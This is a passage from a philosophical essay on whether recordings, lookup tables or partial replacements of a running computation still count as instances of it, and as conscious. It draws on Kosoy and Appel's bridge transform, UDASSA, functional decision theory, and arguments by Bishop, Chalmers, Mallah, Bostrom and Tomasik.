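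Exact copies could still matter indirectly, for instance if both take part in a larger computation. An agent may also have different futures. If the universe runs the agent's program on both a red room and a green room, Kosoy is willing to say there are two copies in that sense, because they have different inputs.

This resembles the rule of counting only the first computation of a result, but it avoids that rule's worst problem, which is having to decide which of two distant machines ran the program first. Either run is enough to establish that the program runs somewhere.

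An agent that reasons this way wouldn't wonder whether it is in the original run or in a recording. If the world contains both, its program runs on that input, and under the theory there is no further fact about which one it is. The recording matters only in a world where nothing else shows what the agent's program outputs. There, the agent would treat the recording as a sign that it exists.

One recorded action may not be enough for an agent to find itself in a recording. For a history to count as a real memory, Kosoy and Appel require the world to reveal every earlier action in it too. Suppose an agent remembers passing through a red room, a green room and a blue room, and raising a hand in each. If a log records all three actions, the whole history counts. It doesn't count if the log records only what the program would do in the blue room after such a history, and nothing else reveals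 what it would have done in the other two. This requirement means the agent doesn't have to take responsibility for copies of itself with false memories.

### Could running more programs make the world worse?

The original transform can show that a program is running but never that it isn't. With the constant bit, α may be {0,1}, but it may also be {0} or {1}. Kosoy and Appel designed the theory this way because a closer look at the world could always reveal some small feature that depends on the output.

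This means that, in practice, the agent must behave as if running more programs is never worse, which Kosoy and Appel call the *monotonicity principle*. The agent plans for the worst case. If it would hate for a certain program to run, the worst case is that the program is already running in some hidden detail of the world. The agent can never rule this out, so its dislike makes no difference to its choices.

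Suppose an agent cares only about experiencing a red room or a green room. A world that runs the agent's program on neither input must be no better than a world that runs it on one of them, which must be no better than a world that runs it on both. For a selfish agent, death is therefore the worst outcome, and extra copies never make things worse. When several copies have different lives, Kosoy and Appel's selfish agent considers only the best-off copy.

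The principle makes the theory useless for asr's puzzle about torture. Even if stored brain states count as running the victim's program, the principle implies that neither they nor the original torture can make the world worse. Kosoy and Appel acknowledge that people can imagine worlds worse than nothing. They suggest that humans may not be perfect physicalists, but also consider that something may be wrong with the theory or that we should accept the result.

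Kosoy later devised a second version of the transform without this requirement, which appeared in April 2025. It starts from the possibilities in which the physical world reveals as little as possible about computations, so a program can count as not running. For the constant bit, it keeps α = {0,1} and drops the alternatives. For the computed bit and the copied bit, α was already as large as the substitution test allows, so both still count as running.

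The revision has a drawback, which also appears when the physical world never varies. An agent that knows nothing about the output concludes that the program isn't running. If it then learns that the output is 1, α becomes {1}, and the agent has to conclude that the program is running, although its description of the physical world hasn't changed. In the original version, learning something could only eliminate possibilities, so it never led the agent to a conclusion it had previously excluded.

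Kosoy and Appel's discussion of the original theory suggests the reply that an agent is part of the physical world, so once it learns the output, a full description of the world would include its memory of that output. This is consistent, but it means that knowing a program's output is enough for the program to count as running, with the agent's memory playing the same role as a record on tape.

### How short a program can find you

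A different rule for locating oneself, called UDASSA (short for "universal distribution plus absolute self-selection assumption"), gives each possible location a weight. According to the wiki page *UDASSA*, Wei Dai first proposed it on an internet mailing list.

*Summary of UDASSA* describes two parts, a way of weighting strings and a self-selection assumption. The weight, or *measure*, of a string is the probability that a universal computer, one that can run any program, outputs it when given random bits as its program. If the shortest program for a string is n bits long, the string's measure is roughly 1/2^n, so each extra bit halves the weight. The self-selection assumption is that you should reason as if your present moment of experience were drawn at random from all such moments, with higher-measure moments more likely.

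A program that contained a complete description of your present moment would be very long. *Summary of UDASSA* suggests that most of the measure of observers like us comes from programs with two parts. The first part generates a universe, and the second part picks out the observer in it and outputs the result.

The second part only has to output the right information, which it can extract from a readable recording of the brain as well as from a working brain. *Summary of UDASSA* lists records of program executions among the objects that have measure, but it doesn't discuss how they affect an observer's weight.

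To see what a recording would contribute, suppose the second part needs 60 bits (an invented figure) to find a live run and read off its states.

| What the second part of the program reads | Length of the second part | Weight compared with the live run |
|---|---|---|
| The live run | 60 bits | 1 |
| A recording in an awkward format | 63 bits | 1/8 |
| A recording in a neat, clearly labelled file | 55 bits | 32 |
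| The awkward recording after encryption with a random 128-bit key | 191 bits | 1/2^131 |

The length of the first part doesn't matter here, because all four programs generate the same universe. The awkward recording adds an eighth to the observer's weight. The neat one adds far more than the run itself does, so an observer who took these numbers seriously would expect to be in that recording. Encryption reduces a recording's weight to almost nothing, unless the key is stored somewhere the program can easily find. This makes the end of asr's series of cases gradual, where many readers had looked for a sharp line.

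This approach gives no weight to Putnam's rock, because a program that read a computation from the rock would have to include the labels that match each minute of the rock's existence to a state of the computation. A program that wrote out the states directly would be shorter.

The recording does well because an observer's moment is just a string. *Summary of UDASSA* requires an observer to include some element of time, which might exclude a single frame, but a sequence of frames has an order in time. A stricter definition could require the output to also describe what the system would have done in other states. For the two-bit machine without input, a tape of the cycle supplies three of the four rows in its rule. The program would have to add the row for (0,0), which takes 2 bits because there are four possible next states, so the recording would lose three quarters of its weight. For a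 brain, so many rows would be missing that a recording of one day would contribute practically nothing. But this requirement adds counterfactual sensitivity to the definition of an observer, and it doesn't follow from measuring program length.

The exact weights also depend on which universal computer is used. *Problems with the Universal Distribution* points out that computability theory doesn't single out a best one, and that which of two information patterns has higher measure can depend on the choice. For example, a built-in command for reading log files would give recordings more weight, while a built-in command for tracing neurons would do the same for brains. A difference of five bits between a run and its recording therefore has no significance until someone justifies a choice of computer.

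UDASSA and Kosoy's theory differ most clearly on copies. In *Summary of UDASSA*, even exact copies add measure. By the same reasoning, a computer two atoms thick might have twice the measure of one that is one atom thick, since a program could read either layer. One can avoid this conclusion by assuming that the program tracks the computer as a whole, but then the measure depends on how the program finds its target. The question doesn't arise in Kosoy's theory, which does not count copies.

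### Predictions that run nothing

Dai later gave up UDASSA for updateless decision theory, in which an agent chooses the best overall policy without first having to estimate where it is. If an agent only has to decide what to do, knowing what depends on its decision may be enough.

The standard example is Newcomb's problem. A very reliable predictor put $1,000 in a transparent box. It also put $1,000,000 in an opaque box if it predicted that you would take only that box, and nothing if it predicted you would take both. The predictor wrote down its prediction yesterday. According to causal decision theory, a common view, you should take both boxes because nothing you do now can change what is in them.

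In 2017, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares set out *functional decision theory*, under which you should do the opposite. On their view, you should ask which output of your decision procedure would have the best results, counting all of that output's effects. The predictor worked out what your procedure would do, so the procedure's output affects both the note and your choice today. You get $1,000,000 if the output is "take one box" and $1,000 if it is "take both".

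The note itself is just ink. It doesn't apply a rule to anything, and nobody needs to think that it runs your decision procedure to see why it matters. What matters is whether its contents depend on your procedure's output, and that depends on how the predictor arrived at them:

- If the predictor simulated you in full, your procedure ran yesterday, and the note is a record of its output.
- If the predictor proved what your procedure would do by some shortcut, the procedure may never have run before today, but the note still depends on its output.
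- If the predictor tossed a coin and happened to be right, the note doesn't depend on your procedure at all, and you should take both boxes.

What you should do depends on where the note came from, even though the note runs no computation in any of the three cases. This differs from the question of whether a lookup runs the computation, where the origin of the table's entries made no difference.

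Even causal reasoning may recommend taking one box if the predictor used a full simulation. You can't tell whether you are the person in front of the boxes or yesterday's simulation, and if you are the simulation, your choice causes the prediction. (This assumes that, as a simulation, you would care about what the real person receives.) If the predictor used the shortcut, there was no earlier run for you to be in, so this reason doesn't apply. Functional decision theory recommends one box in both cases because it relies on how the prediction depends on your decision, not on the possibility that you are in a simulation.

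Kosoy told Filan that infra-Bayesian agents behave more or less like functional decision theorists in such problems. But under the bridge transform, if the note depends on what your program outputs, your program also counts as running on that input, as in the case of the copied bit. An agent can follow Yudkowsky and Soares's advice without accepting this. Suppose a doctor correctly works out, without simulating a patient, that the patient would refuse a painful treatment, and writes this in the patient's file. The patient has reason to care about the note, since it may determine which treatments the doctor offers him, but he has no reason to think that anyone made the decision inside the file.

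## Can a recording or a partial recording count as a fraction of an instance?

Someone could turn a machine into a recording gradually, by disabling its rule a little at a time without changing the actual run. If the first machine in such a series runs the computation and the last one only plays it back, we have to say what the machines in between are doing. Bishop used a series of this kind against Chalmers. Other writers have since described ways the change could be a matter of degree, but they mean quite different things by "degree".

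### Turning a robot into clockwork

Bishop supposes that a robot, R1, has experiences because of the program it runs. R1's camera faces a red square, and the robot keeps reporting that the square is red. At many points in the program, the next state depends on the input. Because the input never changes, R1 takes only one branch at each of these points, so Bishop deletes the unused branches one at a time. By the end, R1 goes through a single fixed series of states, as does R2, a second robot that works like clockwork.

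The same procedure works on the two-bit machine with an input bit u. Suppose it starts at (0,1) and u is 0 at every tick. Its transition table has eight entries, but the run uses only the three that lead from (0,1) to (1,1), then to (1,0), and back to (0,1). We can delete the other five one by one without changing what the lamps do.

If R1 sees bright red and R2 sees nothing, some robot in the series must be the first whose experience is no longer bright red. It differs from the previous robot only in lacking a branch that neither ever takes. Bishop finds it implausible that such a branch could affect an experience, so he concludes that R1 and R2 have the same one. But under Putnam's mapping, any open system goes through R2's series of states, so if R2 sees red, every open system does too.

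A conference talk, *Counterfactual computational vehicles of consciousness* (2006), presents the argument as a dilemma. If a computation needs little or no causal structure, it depends too much on the observer to play a part in a law about consciousness. If it needs as much causal structure as Chalmers requires, the deleted branches become a problem.

The step from the pruned robot to any open system needs more support, though. The pruned two-bit machine still determines each state from the one before. If someone switches its lamps from (0,1) to (1,0), it correctly returns to (0,1). It has lost only its response to u and to the state (0,0), so it isn't yet a recording, let alone a rock.

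Mallah restates the argument in a form that does end in a recording. Someone replaces the parts of a brain, one by one, with parts that produce a fixed series of outputs whatever input they receive. Each new part gives the outputs the old one would have given on this occasion, so the person's behaviour never changes. Once all the parts are new, none responds to any other. In the two-bit box, this would mean driving lamp a from a tape and then doing the same with lamp b.

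### Would anyone notice?

Bishop adapted his argument from one that Chalmers uses to *support* the view that the right organization is enough for experience. Mogensen (2024), in *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, sets out Chalmers's reasoning in detail. (Qualia are the felt qualities of experience, such as the way red looks.)

Dave is watching a loud, colourful basketball game. Someone replaces his neurons, one at a time, with silicon chips that would respond to any input just as the neurons would, until nothing biological is left. Call the resulting system Robot. If Robot has no experiences, then Dave's experience either vanished when one particular chip went in or faded as the chips were added.

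Chalmers rejects the sudden disappearance because the laws of nature don't contain brute jumps, and it would be arbitrary for one to happen at any particular neuron. To rule out fading, he considers Joe, who is about halfway between Dave and Robot. If experience fades, the players' uniforms that look bright red and yellow to Dave might look pale pink and muddy brown to Joe, and the roar of the crowd might be a distant rumble. Yet Joe's chips do what Dave's neurons did, so Joe still says that the colours are vivid, and in a functional sense he believes it. Chalmers thinks it very unlikely that a rational person whose mind functions normally could be so mistaken about his own experience. He concludes that experience doesn't fade and that Robot is conscious.

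Bishop's robots also keep saying that they see bright red. If Joe's reports count against fading, theirs seem to as well. According to Bishop, Chalmers replied that the two cases differ because R1 is sensitive to its input, while R2 isn't and merely acts like a clockwork toy.

Bishop replies with an example about R1's frame store, the memory that holds the current camera image. In the example, damage cuts the frame store off from the camera and leaves it holding a picture of a red square, so R1 reports red whatever is in front of it. Bishop takes it as clear that this loss of sensitivity wouldn't affect the robot's experience, so he thinks the same loss can't matter in R2.

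He is probably right about the damaged camera, but the damaged robot hasn't become clockwork, because its program would still take a different branch and report green if someone put a picture of a green square in the frame store. The robot is like a re-execution with a stored input, whereas R2 has lost the branches.

A better answer is that Chalmers's argument relies on Joe having no functional fault, while the robots in Bishop's series are faulty from the first deletion on. We wouldn't trust a robot to describe its experience if it would also say "red" when its program received an image of a green square, so a mismatch between its reports and its experience is easier to believe than the same mismatch in Joe. Mogensen mentions Ned Block's objection that Joe would be faulty too, since his judgments about his own experience would be badly wrong. If Block is right, both the original argument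 and Bishop's use of it are weaker than they look.

### A brain with pieces missing

Mallah offers a more general reason to distrust such reports. In his *partial-brain argument*, a surgeon removes a small piece of a brain without replacing it. The rest of the brain still receives, from outside, exactly the signals that the missing piece would have sent, either through extreme luck or because someone predicted them. It therefore behaves just as it would have done in a complete brain. The surgeon keeps removing pieces in this way until the whole brain is gone.

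Shortly before the end, only a few neurons are left, far too few to support a mind. Consciousness must therefore have shrunk before that point. When the parts responsible for colour vision are gone, the experience of colour is presumably gone too. But the person can't notice this at any stage, because noticing would require a change in the activity of the remaining brain, and that activity stays the same.

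Mallah then imagines filling the gaps with devices that supply the right signals but can't support consciousness themselves. The part of the brain that is still normal can't tell the difference, so its consciousness is just as partial as before. Chalmers and Bishop both rely on the inference that if nobody noticed a change, nothing changed, and this case blocks it. Mallah accepts that computationalists lose one of their favourite arguments. He thinks their opponents' case is weakened too, because the difficulty of relating experience to computation comes partly from the belief that we are good judges of our own experience.

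People sometimes fail to notice large gaps in what they see. Mallah points out that we see much less detail at the edges of our visual field than in the centre, and we rarely notice. Mogensen mentions Anton syndrome, in which people who are blind because of damage to the visual cortex insist that they can see. Neither case is quite like the partial brain, whose remaining activity is perfectly normal, but both make it easier to believe that a loss could go unnoticed.

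The partial-brain argument also assumes that a piece of brain can keep its own share of the experience when other pieces are missing. Mogensen describes a view on which it can't, which he calls *neural holism*. On this view, activity in one part of the brain is conscious only because it belongs to an overall pattern. Suppose someone replaces all the neurons Dave uses for vision, and no others, with silicon. A neural holist must say that Dave's whole experience continues, that all of it has gone, or that it is unclear which. The holist can't say, as one might expect, that Dave loses only his visual experience. So which parts go first matters a great deal for Mallah but much less for the holist.

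Computation is simpler here, because part of a machine can keep computing without the rest, as the XOR gate did when it was in a different room from lamp a. If a tape drives lamp a while the gate still sets lamp b, the gate's half of the box runs a complete computation, with b as its state and a as an input. We could call the whole box half an instance of the two-bit machine, as long as we mean that it contains one whole instance of a smaller machine.

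### The same experience, but less of it

According to Bostrom's *Quantity of experience* (2006), an experience can come in degrees without losing any of its content. He holds that two brains in the same state have two experiences of the same kind. If they shared a single experience, there might be nothing wrong with copying a brain in severe pain. He adds that the universe may well be infinite, in which case every possible state of a human brain probably occurs somewhere. Nobody could then cause any pain that didn't already exist, if identical brains shared a single experience.

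So the quantity of an experience can double while its quality stays the same, and Bostrom asks when the doubling happens. Suppose a computer made of copper wire runs a conscious program. Someone slides a sheet of insulation lengthwise through every wire, gate and memory register, then pulls the two halves apart to make two thinner computers. Before the insulation went in, no current was crossing the middle, but some would have crossed if one half of a wire had contained an obstacle. Bostrom thinks the second experience begins when the insulation goes in, because only then can the halves compute independently.

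If someone insulates one component after another, at first only fragments of the experience exist twice, but each fragment exists twice in full. This is the same kind of degree as in the partial brain. Bostrom finds another kind by imagining insulation that lets signals through at random, and then computers built from unreliable parts. Such a computer will usually make errors, but sometimes, by chance, it goes through exactly the states it should. Whether it has then run the program depends on how its parts work.

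| How the parts work | What happens on the lucky run | Does the computer run the program? |
|---|---|---|
| Each has a reliable core, which a chance device can disable | The chance devices disable nothing | Yes |
| Each has a reliable core, which a chance device can disable | The devices disable some cores, and the random outputs happen to be right | No |
| Each has a built-in probability of giving the right output, such as 0.99 | Every output happens to be right | To some degree |
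| Each gives random outputs that have nothing to do with its inputs | Every output happens to be right | No |

Bostrom applies Klein's dispositional account to the parts with reliable cores. When the cores are live, the parts have the dispositions that the program requires, and the run uses them. When the cores are disabled, the parts only mimic the program by chance.

The other two kinds of part belong to a series that goes from perfectly reliable parts, with which the program certainly runs, to pure randomizers, with which it doesn't. Bostrom finds it implausible that the whole experience disappears at some exact level of reliability. It can't disappear piece by piece either, because all the parts are equally unreliable, so no piece would disappear before another. He concludes that the quantity of experience falls smoothly while its quality stays the same, so a computer in the middle of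 the series might have, say, 0.85 of a mind.

A pain that went down from 1 unit to 0.3 in this way would feel no milder. There would be less pain only in the sense that there is less when one person is in pain instead of two. Joe's experience could therefore fade without his being wrong about anything, because the uniforms would look as bright to him as they do to Dave. Bostrom points out that this possibility undermines Chalmers's argument, though it doesn't show that the conclusion is false.

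Mogensen objects that if the quality stays the same until the quantity reaches zero, a rich and detailed experience still disappears suddenly. That is true, but by then there is hardly any of it left to disappear. Mogensen's own analogy helps Bostrom. Someone writes a sentence about Kim's bright yellow socks repeatedly, pressing more lightly each time. The writing gets fainter, but it still describes bright socks until there is no sentence left.

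The randomizers at the end of the series are the closest thing to a recording in Bostrom's paper. Suppose a coin toss replaces the XOR gate in the two-bit box. About once in 1,024 attempts, the coin will give lamp b the right values for ten ticks in a row. Even then, lamp b's values don't depend on what the lamps showed a moment earlier, and they wouldn't if a tape drove lamp b either. The tape is right every time, but only because someone recorded the right values. If the coin doesn't compute XOR on its lucky run, the tape doesn't either. On this scale, a full recording seems to count as zero rather than a small fraction of an instance.

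The scale is hard to apply to intermediate cases. Suppose one gate has a reliable core, but 2% of the time a chance device replaces the core with a coin toss. Another gate has a built-in 0.99 probability of giving the right output. Both are right 99% of the time, and no test of their outputs could distinguish them. But on a run in which the first gate's core isn't replaced, that gate counts in full and the second only in part. This difference may be acceptable, since lookup tables also differ from live machines only on the inside. With a real transistor, though, it may be unclear whether noise switches off its normal behaviour or is part of it.

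Bostrom doesn't give a formula for the quantity either. If a computer has two gates, each with a reliability of 0.9, we might average the reliabilities and get 0.9, or multiply them and get 0.81. With a billion such gates, the average is still 0.9, but the product is practically zero.

### No definite number of subjects

Bostrom mentions that we could also describe the middle of his series by saying it is *indeterminate* whether the computer runs the program. Mogensen uses a similar idea to resist Chalmers's argument. He assumes, for the sake of argument, that consciousness is a certain overall pattern of brain activity. "Brain activity" is vague, so when half of Joe's neurons are silicon, it may be indeterminate whether his head contains any. It is then also indeterminate whether he has Dave's experience, although he definitely has no other experience.

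Mogensen adds that a statement can be true to a greater or lesser degree. There are many acceptable ways of making "brain activity" precise, and as the chips go in, fewer of them still cover Joe. The statement that he has Dave's experience then becomes less true with every chip. A lower degree of truth differs from a smaller quantity of experience, because "someone is in pain" doesn't become truer when a second person is in pain.

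The number of minds might be unclear in the same way. In *When Counting Conscious Subjects, the Result Needn't Always Be a Determinate Whole Number*, Schwitzgebel and Nelson (2025) define a conscious subject as a bundle of experiences that occur together, as when someone tastes a cake while remembering a town. They argue that the number of subjects in a system may be indeterminate or, as a separate possibility, may be definite but not whole.

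Suppose that consciousness depends on a "global workspace" that shares information around the brain, and that a workspace of size 1,000 contains no subject while a workspace of size 2,000 contains exactly one subject. A workspace of a size in between might contain a definite fraction of a subject, or there might be no fact about whether it contains zero subjects or one.

Schwitzgebel and Nelson defend this by pointing out that, on almost any scientific theory, consciousness depends on processes that can change by tiny steps. Someone who insists on definite whole numbers must therefore make the strong claim that no series of tiny steps, in any possible animal or machine, ever passes through an unclear case. Integrated information theory does always give a whole number, but it allows a minute change in a system's structure to alter that number by any amount.

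A single fraction may not describe every unclear case. In one example, an AI consists of a large computer in orbit and 200 robots on a planet's surface, each with its own processor. The whole system is plausibly one subject if its parts have enough connections, and 200 or 201 subjects if they have very few. For a system between these extremes, the answer "101" would wrongly suggest a group of 101 ordinary people.

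Schwitzgebel and Nelson argue that when it is indeterminate whether there is a subject, there is no one definite thing that being the system is like. They answer that anyone who makes the natural objection that we can't imagine being such a system is asking for the impossible.

Their definition also separates a partial mind from a fraction of a mind. They describe a man who feels the warmth of his tea, tastes a cake and remembers his past. If we take away the warmth and the taste, what remains is a whole subject with fewer experiences, not a third of a subject. The same is true of Mallah's shrinking brain until very near the end.

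Schwitzgebel and Nelson don't discuss recordings, but their reasoning can be tried on Bishop's robots. It may well be unclear how many of the robots are conscious, but which computations they run isn't unclear in the same way, because each robot has an exact list of the transitions it can make. On Chalmers's definition, the first deletion stops the robot from running its original program, though the new program differs only in one unused branch. It is harder to say whether the new program is still good enough for seeing red, which is a question about minds.

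### Choosing how much to care

Perhaps there is no hidden fact about how much experience a machine has. Tomasik, in *Which Computations Do I Care About?*, argues that suffering isn't a quantity like mass, which a physical system has or lacks. On his view, when we call a process suffering, we are deciding that it is similar enough to our own suffering for us to care about it. Because similarity comes in degrees, this decision can too.

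Tomasik uses degrees to deal with Putnam's rock and similar cases. Someone can always find a contorted interpretation under which a wall is running a mind, but he would give more complicated interpretations less weight. The wall would then count for almost nothing, and he wouldn't have to prove that its weight is exactly zero.

He thinks a giant lookup table probably isn't conscious, because what matters is going through the algorithm and not just finding out the answer. He is less concerned about lookups in part of a brain. He would hardly mind if memoization replaced a subroutine far from the processing he regards as the core of consciousness, but he would mind more the closer it came to that core. The value of a memoized re-run could then depend on which results it fetched as well as how many.

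Tomasik also imagines wind that happens to blow dust about in the same pattern as the firing of a conscious brain's neurons. In slightly different conditions, the dust would not have matched the neurons. He says that counterfactuals like this may affect his judgment, but he doesn't require them, and he thinks that "Boltzmann brains", which form by chance, matter morally.

However, chance brains and blown dust may deserve different treatment. A brain that came together by chance could have working connections for the second it lasted, so that its neurons made one another fire. Specks of dust have no such connections, so they are like Bostrom's randomizers, which don't run the program however well they match it. If Tomasik gives weight to the dust, he presumably has to give some to a playback of a brain too, since the playback matches the same firing far more regularly.

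On Tomasik's view, two people could know everything about a playback and still give it different weights without either being mistaken. He accepts that one could in principle care about anything, though most people want to treat cases alike when they differ only in trivial ways. His weights might help someone decide whether to delete a file of stored brain states or stop a machine from reading it. But whether the taped two-bit box applies the XOR rule doesn't depend on how much anyone cares about the box.

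### Scoring the two-bit machine

One could try to measure how close a partial recording comes to the original by counting the states from which it would continue correctly. None of these writers proposes such a score, and the one in the next table is only an illustration. The table uses the two-bit machine without input, at a tick when the lamps show (0,1) and the next entry on any tape is (1,1). We force the lamps into each of the four possible states and see what they show next.

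| Box | From (0,1) | From (1,1) | From (1,0) | From (0,0) | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Live, with an XOR gate | (1,1) | (1,0) | (0,1) | (0,0) | 4 of 4 |
| Tape drives lamp a only | (1,1) | (1,0) | (1,1) | (1,0) | 2 of 4 |
| Tape drives lamp b only | (1,1) | (1,1) | (0,1) | (0,1) | 2 of 4 |
| Tape drives both lamps | (1,1) | (1,1) | (1,1) | (1,1) | 1 of 4 |
| Live, with a NAND gate | (1,1) | (1,0) | (0,1) | (0,1) | 3 of 4 |

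As one would hope, the live box scores highest, followed by the half-taped boxes and then the full recording. But the recording's score of 1 out of 4 doesn't make it a quarter of an instance. A box whose lamps always went to (1,1) would get the same score at this tick, and a box that picked its next state at random would match it on average. If we marked each lamp separately, the recording would score a half, because each of its lamps is right in two of the four cases.

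The NAND box scores higher than either half-taped box, but it is a complete machine that follows a different rule, not three quarters of an XOR machine. The score measures how far a box agrees with the XOR rule, which doesn't establish how much of the rule the box applies.

The lazy box, built on the same plan as Olympia, shows this more clearly. It takes every state from its tape in the undisturbed run but still scores 4 of 4, because it would stop the tape and bring in its spare XOR gate if the lamps were ever wrong.

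Now suppose that someone puts glue on the switch that would stop the tape. The switch never moves in the undisturbed run, so the glue changes nothing that happens. But if anyone forces the lamps into another state, the tape will simply carry on to (1,1), and the score drops to 1 of 4. (If someone blocked the spare gate instead, the tape would stop and the lamps might just stay as they were. That happens to be correct for (0,0), so the score would be 2.)

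If the amount of experience in a machine followed this score, gluing a motionless switch would remove three quarters of a toothache. Maudlin found it absurd that a piece of metal touching nothing could remove a whole toothache, and removing three quarters of one is hardly less absurd. Making the change gradual doesn't help. If the glue dries slowly and the switch would still work with probability p at a given moment, the expected score is 1 + 3p, which falls smoothly from 4 to 1. This deals with Maudlin's puzzle about the exact moment at which Olympia's rusting chains become too weak, but it doesn't explain why the strength of a chain should affect a toothache when nothing pulls on the chain.

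The partial brain avoids this difficulty because the surgeon removes neurons that were firing, so the activity shrinks along with the experience. Bostrom's quantity might avoid it too, because it depends on how reliable the dispositions used in a run are, and the lazy box never uses its switch or its spare gate. But then the glue makes no difference because unused parts don't count, as Klein had already proposed, and this explanation doesn't need fractions.

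However, Bostrom can't always ignore what never happens. In his copper computer example, the insulation goes in where no current was flowing. The same signals pass along the same wires as before, yet he holds that there are now two experiences instead of one. Anyone who accepts this can't object in principle to a toothache that depends on a piece of metal nothing touches.
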